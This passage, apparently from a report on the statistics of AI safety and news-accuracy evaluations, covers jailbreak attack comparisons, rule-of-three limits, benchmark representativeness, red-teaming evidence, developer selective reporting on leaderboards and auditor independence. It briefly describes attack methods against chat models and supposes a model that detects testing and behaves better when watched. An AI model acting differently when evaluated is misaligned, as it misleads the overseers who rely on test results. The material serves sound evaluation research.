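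Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison involves two methods of attacking the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, which varies the settings of the model's text generator, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests. An older method called GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses per request with their own method and used software to pick the most promising one, while they generated only one response per request with GCG. If a request has just a 1% chance of working each time, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. The same problem would arise in a comparison of two companies' models if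 testers gave one model more chances to fail.

They also measured how much repetition could achieve by itself. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of attack methods and put them to Llama 2 7B Chat with no trick at all, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% with a single try and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods. (The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable.)

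Some of those 160 requests also fail the second condition. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it isn't unsafe. A judge can also break the condition, even if it is equally accurate for both systems. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each truly fail half the time and the judge correctly judges 80% of each system's outputs, yet the measured failure rates average 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of the first system's failures and 30% of its sound outputs, but 76% and 16% for the second system. So auditors should check the judge's two error rates separately for each system.

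Even a fair comparison can use too few prompts to give a precise result. The usual collections of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also ran one attack on one model with several reasonable technical settings, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A ten-point difference between two laboratories' results could easily come from differences in such settings.

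Comparison is even harder when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set, the chance is 23%.

The auditor must also decide whether the claim is about the questions on the test or about others like them. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected score across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. When NIST evaluated 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither measure covers ordinary use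 unless the questions resemble it. OpenAI's hard prompts often missed the direction of a change in real use, so a ranking based on test questions may not hold there either.

### Failures are rarer than a stated limit

Auditors often find no failures in a batch of outputs. A short calculation then gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the rate may not be zero.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the auditor draws n outputs independently at random. Each output has probability 1 − p of being sound, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. Now find the value of p at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty event:

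**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the *rule of three*. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit because at any higher failure rate, the auditor would get a clean sample less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30, when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

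According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all those an attacker might build, the upper limit on the attack success rate would still be 3/129, or 2.3%.

The rule also gives the sample size an audit needs. Supporting a claim that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Planning for exactly that many is risky, because a system that fails at half the stated limit, and so should pass, will still produce at least one failure in such a sample 78% of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An auditor with enough resources should draw a larger sample and decide beforehand how many failures it may contain.

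Two further things raise the limit: missed failures and the number of kinds of failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, recommends first checking how thoroughly researchers looked for events when they report none. If an AI audit's judge catches only half of real failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. An auditor who finds none of 20 different kinds of failure and quotes 3/n for each has 20 chances to be wrong. A simple correction raises each limit to about 6/n, which gives 95% confidence that all 20 hold at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops more refined methods for the same problem.

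### The limit holds only for the population sampled

The rule of three limits the failure rate only in the population the auditor sampled. Suppose a model fails only on Welsh prompts. An auditor could test it on a million English prompts, find no failures, and report an upper limit of three in a million, even if the model failed in every Welsh conversation. The example is plausible, since Beyer and colleagues describe the usual safety prompts as short, repetitive, single-turn and in English only.

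Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Measured by shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. Measured by meaning, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would not represent ordinary use.

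This is good evidence that a clean run on either set doesn't reliably indicate how few failures to expect in everyday conversations. But because the real queries came from ordinary users, it isn't evidence that the benchmarks misrepresent real attacks. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from everyday use and still resemble what attackers do, as its designers intend. Testing this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

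Attackers also change their methods. After 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, still advised against deploying a system in which such an attack could do irreversible damage. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at one in 2,000 for attempts like those 6,000, but that limit doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method.

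### How much a clean result should change belief

Someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur answers by comparing two hypotheses. Either the model is unsafe and fails at some rate p, or it is acceptable and fails at half that rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean run on n prompts,

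**likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n**

With p at 1% and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the ratio is about 0.07, which shifts the odds roughly 14-fold towards the acceptable model. With p at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, which shifts the odds only 1.3-fold, and few decisions should depend on a shift that small.

At a 1% failure rate, a clean run needs 138 prompts to shift the odds twofold, 458 to shift them tenfold and 915 to shift them a hundredfold. Kaur separately calls for 299 prompts, so that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing cleanly, which is the rule of three again. All these numbers grow about tenfold when the failure rate is ten times lower.

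Kaur then asks whether a run with no failures is stronger or weaker evidence than a run with exactly one failure in the same number of prompts. The table shows the answers for 520 prompts as shifts in the odds.

| Unsafe model's failure rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7-fold towards acceptable | 6.8-fold towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7-fold towards acceptable | 1.8-fold towards acceptable |
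| 0.1% | 1.3-fold towards acceptable | 1.5-fold towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03-fold towards acceptable | 1.9-fold towards unsafe |

The two results are equally strong at a rate of 0.133%, where they shift the odds about 1.4-fold in opposite directions. Above that rate the clean run is the stronger evidence, and below it the single failure is. Kaur offers this as an unexpected point in favour of benchmarks, but it is less surprising given that the single failure also points to a lower failure rate in the top two rows. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one suggests a lower rate. One reproduced failure is still enough to settle the claim about possibility.

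### A test must separate safe models from unsafe ones

The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, where a skilled search can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed benchmark. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, so the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when the unsafe model fails at a rate of 0.1%.

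If the campaign would instead break both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure would be equally rare with either, so it would be no evidence of which kind was tested. If the rates were 90% for one kind and 85% for the other, five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. (Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and didn't measure them.) A published attack success rate of 90% is consistent with all of these cases.

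To use a failed search as evidence of safety, the auditor has to know how the procedure performs on dangerous models and on safe ones. Measuring the first requires a *positive control*, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, Kaur writes, but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. Measuring the second is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. And if the model under test can detect that it is being tested and behaves better because of it, the positive control will make the procedure look more powerful than it is.

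For very rare failures, larger benchmarks soon become impractical. Even with 100,000 prompts, a run with no failures can't shift the odds twofold if the unsafe model's failure rate is below about 0.0014%. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, whereas an ordinary test only records whether one answer was harmful. They take the ten riskiest prompts in a small set and extrapolate to the riskiest prompt that a much larger set would contain. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the small set and the later queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

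### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's formulas assume that trials are independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 don't fit this assumption. If every attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. Gray Swan found 33.6% and 63%. The most likely explanation is that some targets were much harder to break than others, so an attacker who had already failed 50 times was probably facing a hard one. An auditor who makes 100 attempts on one target therefore learns much less about the system than one who makes a single attempt on each of 100 targets.

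Benchmarks have the same weakness, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean run then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur calls this a rough shortcut, and a model designed for clustered results gives about 1.2% on the same assumptions, which is still at least twice the limit calculated from the number of prompts alone.

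In an adaptive campaign, the red-teamer bases each prompt on the last reply, so the whole campaign is one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. Running a second trial means starting again from scratch. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a separate trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formulas in their own favour.

For AI agents that carry out long tasks, what a clean record shows also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a setback. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024) of whether two Gemini models could complete a potentially dangerous task with four stages. The testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each stage, and neither model completed any stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at a stage an agent could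 make in real use with the record still showing, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every setback sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, but only 10 if it keeps the stages it has already passed, because it then no longer needs four successes in a row.

Both answers assume that no hidden condition affects all the attempts together. Suppose that in 1% of deployments an agent has access to a tool that gets it through every stage, and that otherwise it always fails. If each stage is tested separately from a fresh start, the agent will pass each one 1% of the time. For a task with two stages, multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of finishing, but the real chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. Testing the stages separately can't reveal such a link, but auditors can look for one by also running the whole task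 from start to finish. Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that estimates built up from separate stages can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

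## When developers and the evaluators they pay choose

The calculations for clean results depend on readers seeing every run. A developer that tests its own model can change the test, swap the model or leave out a result, and it also sets the terms of access for most outsiders. This control doesn't always make the model look better, because developers also have good reason to look for failures. They need to find failures to fix them, and a failure discovered after release usually does more damage than one caught before.

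### Choosing and preparing for tests

As with its challenging prompts, OpenAI built a test for mental-health emergencies from conversations its models had handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the scores of two versions of ChatGPT's default model. The August version followed the company's policy in 27% of cases and the October version in 93%. OpenAI did not have this test when it launched the August version. By the time it published that version's score, the better version had been in use for more than three weeks, which made the failure much easier to admit.

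When developers evaluate their own models, they can focus on deliberate provocation and neglect ordinary use. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten reports in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic assessed their own models, and found 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination. Of these, 17 assumed a user trying to provoke bad behaviour or otherwise tried to elicit biased or hateful text. Everyday uses were largely missing, though these can also reveal bias. When other researchers asked a model for a story about a star student who mentors a struggling one, the star was John and the struggling student was Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico. The models in the review are now old, and it covered only one kind of harm. But the pattern is plausible, because a single shocking reply can embarrass a company in a way that a slight bias across thousands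 of harmless-looking stories does not.

When an outside body sets the test, the developer still chooses how to prepare. Even without seeing the questions, it can train mainly on the kinds of task it knows the test contains. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard (2026) treat this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will score models, the developer trains whichever model it expects to score best, and the evaluator then runs the test. The evaluator wants a model that does well at everything people use it for, but it knows only some of those uses. The researchers prove that if a fixed, published list of tasks omits some uses, there are always cases in which the developer's best choice is worse for society than another model it could have trained.

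Their remedy is to keep the list private and score the model on a task drawn from it at random. A developer that can't predict the task does best to train for everything it thinks might come up, which may include uses the evaluator has never heard of. The loss to society is then at most

**4 × B × D**

where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's guess about the test differs from what people really do with the model. The loss can never exceed B in any case, so the formula is informative only when D is below a quarter. A developer that expects mostly English mathematics problems would probably be well outside that range.

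A score from one task is also very noisy. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by about k, but each round shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. Suppose the developer starts with a correct picture of how people use the model and then learns from the tasks it sees. After m tasks, the limit on the loss is 4B × m / (m + F), where F is the number of tasks that exist. Once m reaches a third of F, the limit is B or higher. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators must keep adding new kinds of task, because new questions of the old kinds will not stop developers from specialising.

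### Choosing which version to submit

These theorems assume that a developer cares only about its score. The ranking developers have had most reason to care about is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Software converts the votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are computed from game results. Developers quote their Arena rank when they launch a model.

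Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models in secret testing, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site over three months and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those in a separate ranking for questions about images. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. Arena published scores only for models that the developer went on to release, so a developer could test many variants and reveal only one. The ranked version was also not guaranteed to be the one people could use.

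Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves. They entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops these models and competes in the ranking.)

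Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January.

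Private tests also give developers training material, because each variant collects users' questions. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copy with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Improving on Arena prompts but not on a broad exam is the narrow preparation that Truong and colleagues describe. Arena objected that an AI judge, not its voters, decides which model wins on ArenaHard, so the effect on the real ranking could differ.

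### Publishing the best of several equal variants

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, and each measured score is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. With one variant, the error averages zero. With two, the developer keeps the larger of two errors, which averages 0.56σ. In general,

**expected published score = true score + cσ**

where c depends only on N. If the errors follow a normal distribution, c is 1.16 for five variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The 95% margins on the two identical copies were roughly 20 points either way, which puts σ at about 10 points.

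A developer that publishes the lowest of several failure rates gains in the same way. The last column of the table assumes that every variant fails on 2% of outputs and that the developer tests 1,000 outputs from each.

| Equal variants tested | Points added to the ranking score (σ = 10) | Failure rate published (truth: 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 15 | 1.3% |
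| 27 | 20 | 1.2% |

The gain rises slowly with the number of variants. Four times as many votes would halve σ and therefore the gain.

Selective reporting distorts clean results, those with no failures, more. By the rule of three, a variant that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of a clean test on 1,000 outputs. If N variants each fail at that rate, the chance that at least one gets a clean test is 1 − 0.95^N, or 40% for ten variants and 75% for 27. If a developer published only the clean run, the 0.3% upper limit on the failure rate would warrant much less than 95% confidence.

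Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains in ranking score, though the paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, Arena's figure corresponds to a σ of about 5 points, while a 100-point gain from ten variants would need a σ of 65. That is far more than the noise in the votes, so the variants would have to differ in quality. Picking the best of them isn't a bias if the developer releases that variant.

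Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of abandoned variants, and to cap the number of private tests, for example at three at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further by marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until there are enough fresh votes. But developers may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results in private.

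Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a variant that was lucky in the first test is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But they have to outweigh the old votes. If Arena pooled 2,000 fresh votes with 3,000 from the private test, about 60% of the bonus would remain.

### Choosing which rates to publish

A developer that reports what happens in its users' conversations risks press coverage and criticism that a rival can avoid by reporting nothing. OpenAI took that risk in October 2025 with *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, with some overlap, have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026)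 cites about 850 million weekly users for December 2025, which would make these groups about 600,000 and 1.3 million people.

OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might change materially. It explained that a detector sensitive enough to be useful also raises false alarms, and reported that the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. It did not say how many conversations it had examined, how often the detector was wrong or how wide the margin of error was. Georgetown Law (2025) complained that OpenAI had not explained why it counted these conditions and left out others, such as substance abuse, and had not committed to regular updates.

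For conditions this rare, the detector's error rates can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that 0.07% is the share of users it flagged, and that it catches 80% of real cases. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, the true share is about 0.075%. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000, the true share is about 0.025%, a third as large. Outsiders had no way to tell which estimate was closer to the true share.

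These shares of users also don't show how often ChatGPT answered badly. For real traffic, OpenAI published only the change in that rate, estimating that the October update had cut responses that fell short of its standard by 65%. That could mean a fall from 40% to 14% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI published actual failure rates only for its difficult test conversations, which don't represent real use. In those about suicide and self-harm, the rate fell from 23% to 9%.

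Developers also make a selection when they publish nothing. *A pragmatic classification framework* used OpenAI's rate to estimate how often ChatGPT gives undesired responses in such conversations, and noted that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Someone who ranked the companies by their published numbers would fault only OpenAI, because it had published one.

### What outside evaluators depend on

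Outsiders could check such figures if they had the data, but they need the developer's consent unless a law gives them a right of access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says outside assessments can complement the work of a company's internal teams "where appropriate". In practice, the company mostly decides when an assessment is appropriate, what the evaluator may examine, and for how long.

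Evaluators have been fairly open about these limits. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. Such a test is more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there. In its report on GPT-5 that August, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. This had not happened with the other reports on its site. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models. An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer without earning a fee, because if it turns down restrictive terms it loses access as well as any money.

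Transluce, another research group, got better terms for the mental-health evaluation it published in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from eight developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the bare models that most evaluators test. OpenAI and Anthropic also provided anonymised data on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health support. Transluce published a dataset drawn from it, along with a template of its contracts and a statement of its working conditions. The apps no longer offered older models such as GPT-4o, so Transluce could test these only through the interface for software developers and could not reproduce what most of their users had experienced. The three companies that granted special access may well be the ones that expected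 to do well.

Access alone may not be enough. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an early audit by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic had expected the work to be straightforward, but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help. The auditors kept the details of their method to themselves, as auditors usually do. After reading the final report, Anthropic said it could have helped them bring out more of the worrying behaviour if it had known what they were trying. But telling a developer how the test works also lets it prepare.

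An evaluator that sells its services has future sales to think about. Arena started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue and that customers pay for what they use. Arena thus publicly ranks companies that are also its customers and can stop buying at short notice. When the service launched, Arena, then called LMArena, promised to evaluate every released model by the same method regardless of commercial interest. Nothing in the dispute over private testing shows that it has broken this promise. If the money did influence Arena, it would more likely affect small decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as who gets scarce capacity for private tests.

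### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluter

The best evidence on whether an auditor's findings depend on who pays comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor from a list of approved firms, often for less than proper measurements would have cost.

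Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules:

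- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, so the plant had no hold over the money
- independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more

Independent engineers also took readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully at the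 plants that weren't paying them. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs.

This is strong evidence that the terms on which auditors are hired can corrupt an audit, and that changing those terms can fix the problem. The plants got all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or the accuracy bonus, or whether any one of them alone would have the same effect.

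The back-checks would carry over to AI most easily. A second team can rejudge a random sample of the same logged outputs, which is easier than remeasuring a chimney whose emissions change from day to day. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because Gujarat had dozens of firms that could do the same routine job, while only a handful of groups can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for what the auditor found. An AI developer that faces no such penalty has less reason to respond to an honest report.

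The larger difference is that auditors in Gujarat reported false readings of things the rules required them to measure, while the documented problems in AI evaluation concern which versions, logs and findings a developer lets others see. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. Even an auditor chosen at random and paid from a public fund would report too low a failure rate if the developer handed over only its best variant or a log without the worst conversations. So the experiment supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay auditors, but it did not test any way to stop developers from choosing which outputs auditors see.

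## When critics, red-teamers and users choose

Anyone can test a public AI assistant by typing questions into it, and the developer can't stop them from publishing a bad result. But critics, red-teamers and ordinary users choose outputs for their own reasons, most of which favour failures. A newspaper, for instance, is unlikely to run a story about an assistant that answered correctly.

### The broadcasters' test of news answers

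One of the largest outside tests was designed to avoid this. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC led the work with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters. The EBU published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

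The organisers took the questions from audiences' search engine queries, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?". They kept the 30 longlisted questions on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could cite. They ignored difficulty and state that this was not adversarial testing.

The questions were still not a probability sample of what people ask assistants about the news. The organisers had to settle the list early, so it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. That probably made the test easier than real use. Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted their blocks. These changes gave the assistants better sources but also more chances to misquote them, so they could have made the test easier or harder.

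The judges were 271 journalists from the same broadcasters, who did not know which assistant had written which answer. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. Broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, and the foreword asks regulators to consider acting, so the judges' employers had a stake in the result. Project teams did recheck every issue that a journalist had called significant, which would catch ratings that were too harsh but miss most that were too lenient.

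The headline figure of 45% counts answers with at least one significant issue of any kind. On its web page for the report, the EBU makes the stronger claim that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". But the 45% would include an answer that got every fact right and gave no source. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with facts or quotations. The assistants rank differently depending on which problem is counted. The last column here, calculated from the counts in the EBU's appendix, covers factual accuracy without quotations.

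| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini has by far the worst headline figure and the fewest significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the overall 45% would be about 34%.

The choice of questions also matters a great deal. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The broadcasters judged 2,709 answers to only 30 questions. If the unpublished rates were spread evenly between those extremes, using another 30 questions of the same kind could move the average by about 4 points either way. The usual formula, which treats all 2,709 answers as independent, would give a margin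 of less than 2 points.

The EBU says the study aimed to assess the "overall scale and prevalence" of problems in answers to news questions. The study is better evidence of this than most outside tests because nobody picked the questions to cause mistakes. But it gives only a rough estimate for prominent international stories in mid-2025, and it weights each question equally, regardless of how many people asked it.

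The most reliable sign of change comes from the BBC, which had run a similar test some months before the larger study. Its share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) was then looking for a way to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the larger study's 45% figure more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers.

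### Tests built from false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on known falsehoods instead of common questions. For each round of its *AI False Claims Monitor*, staff take ten claims from its catalogue of provably false ones spreading online and write three prompts about each. One comes from an "innocent user" who wants the facts, one assumes that the claim is true, and one comes from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. Analysts then class each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. NewsGuard usually headlines the share classed as misinformation, which was more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

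That percentage applies to people who ask about a falsehood now in circulation, if a third of them believe it and another third want to spread it. Critics have complained that such prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is "a feature, not a bug", because real users include believers and propagandists, and that the three styles reflect the full range of user behaviour.

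The innocent, leading and malign prompts may well cover the spectrum of users, but nothing in the method shows that the three groups are equally common. Suppose a chatbot repeats the falsehood for 15% of innocent prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones. Weighting the three equally gives a score of 35%. If 80% of the people who ask about such claims are innocent, 15% are believers who ask leading questions and 5% are malign, they get the falsehood about 20% of the time. Most questions to a chatbot aren't about a current falsehood. NewsGuard (2025) also calls its work "red-teaming analysis", which is the more accurate description.

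Whether chatbots seem to be getting better or worse can depend on whether the headline figure counts refusals as failures. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the misinformation share had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. It also noted that most chatbots in 2024 had been trained to decline most questions about news and politics. By mid-2025 refusals were rare, and the EBU's broadcasters met only 17 refusals in 3,113 questions. Suppose a chatbot declines 30 of 100 prompts and repeats the falsehood in 21 of the 70 it answers. If it starts answering every prompt and repeats the falsehood at the same rate, its misinformation share rises from 21% to 30%. But in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, an audit of seven languages, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) used a failure rate that also counts non-responses. On that measure, the same chatbot would improve,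 from 51% to 30%.

Scores for single chatbots are even less reliable. Axios reported that Gemini's share had risen from 7% to 17%. With 30 prompts each time, that is a rise from two answers to five, which could easily be chance. NewsGuard usually publishes only the average because it considers the weakness common to the whole industry.

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR ran a milder version with NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and no malign prompts. NPR's staff judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks and counted muddled answers as failures. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such queries are "rare" and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context, so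 the dispute was again about both how the questions were selected and how the answers were judged.

Google is surely right that few people ask these questions, but their rarity matters less when comparing AI tools with ordinary search engines, which NPR also tested. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. This comparison is useful to someone deciding where to look up a suspicious story, though NPR had to use a different test for a page of links than for an answer.

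The summaries from Google and Microsoft's Bing are harder to compare with each other, because the two failure rates cover different sets of questions. Google showed a summary for all but three of the 30 questions. Bing showed one for fewer than half, and its own software chose which. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said that it had updated some responses too. A retest with the same questions would therefore show an improvement that might not extend to any others.

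### What red-teamers are rewarded for

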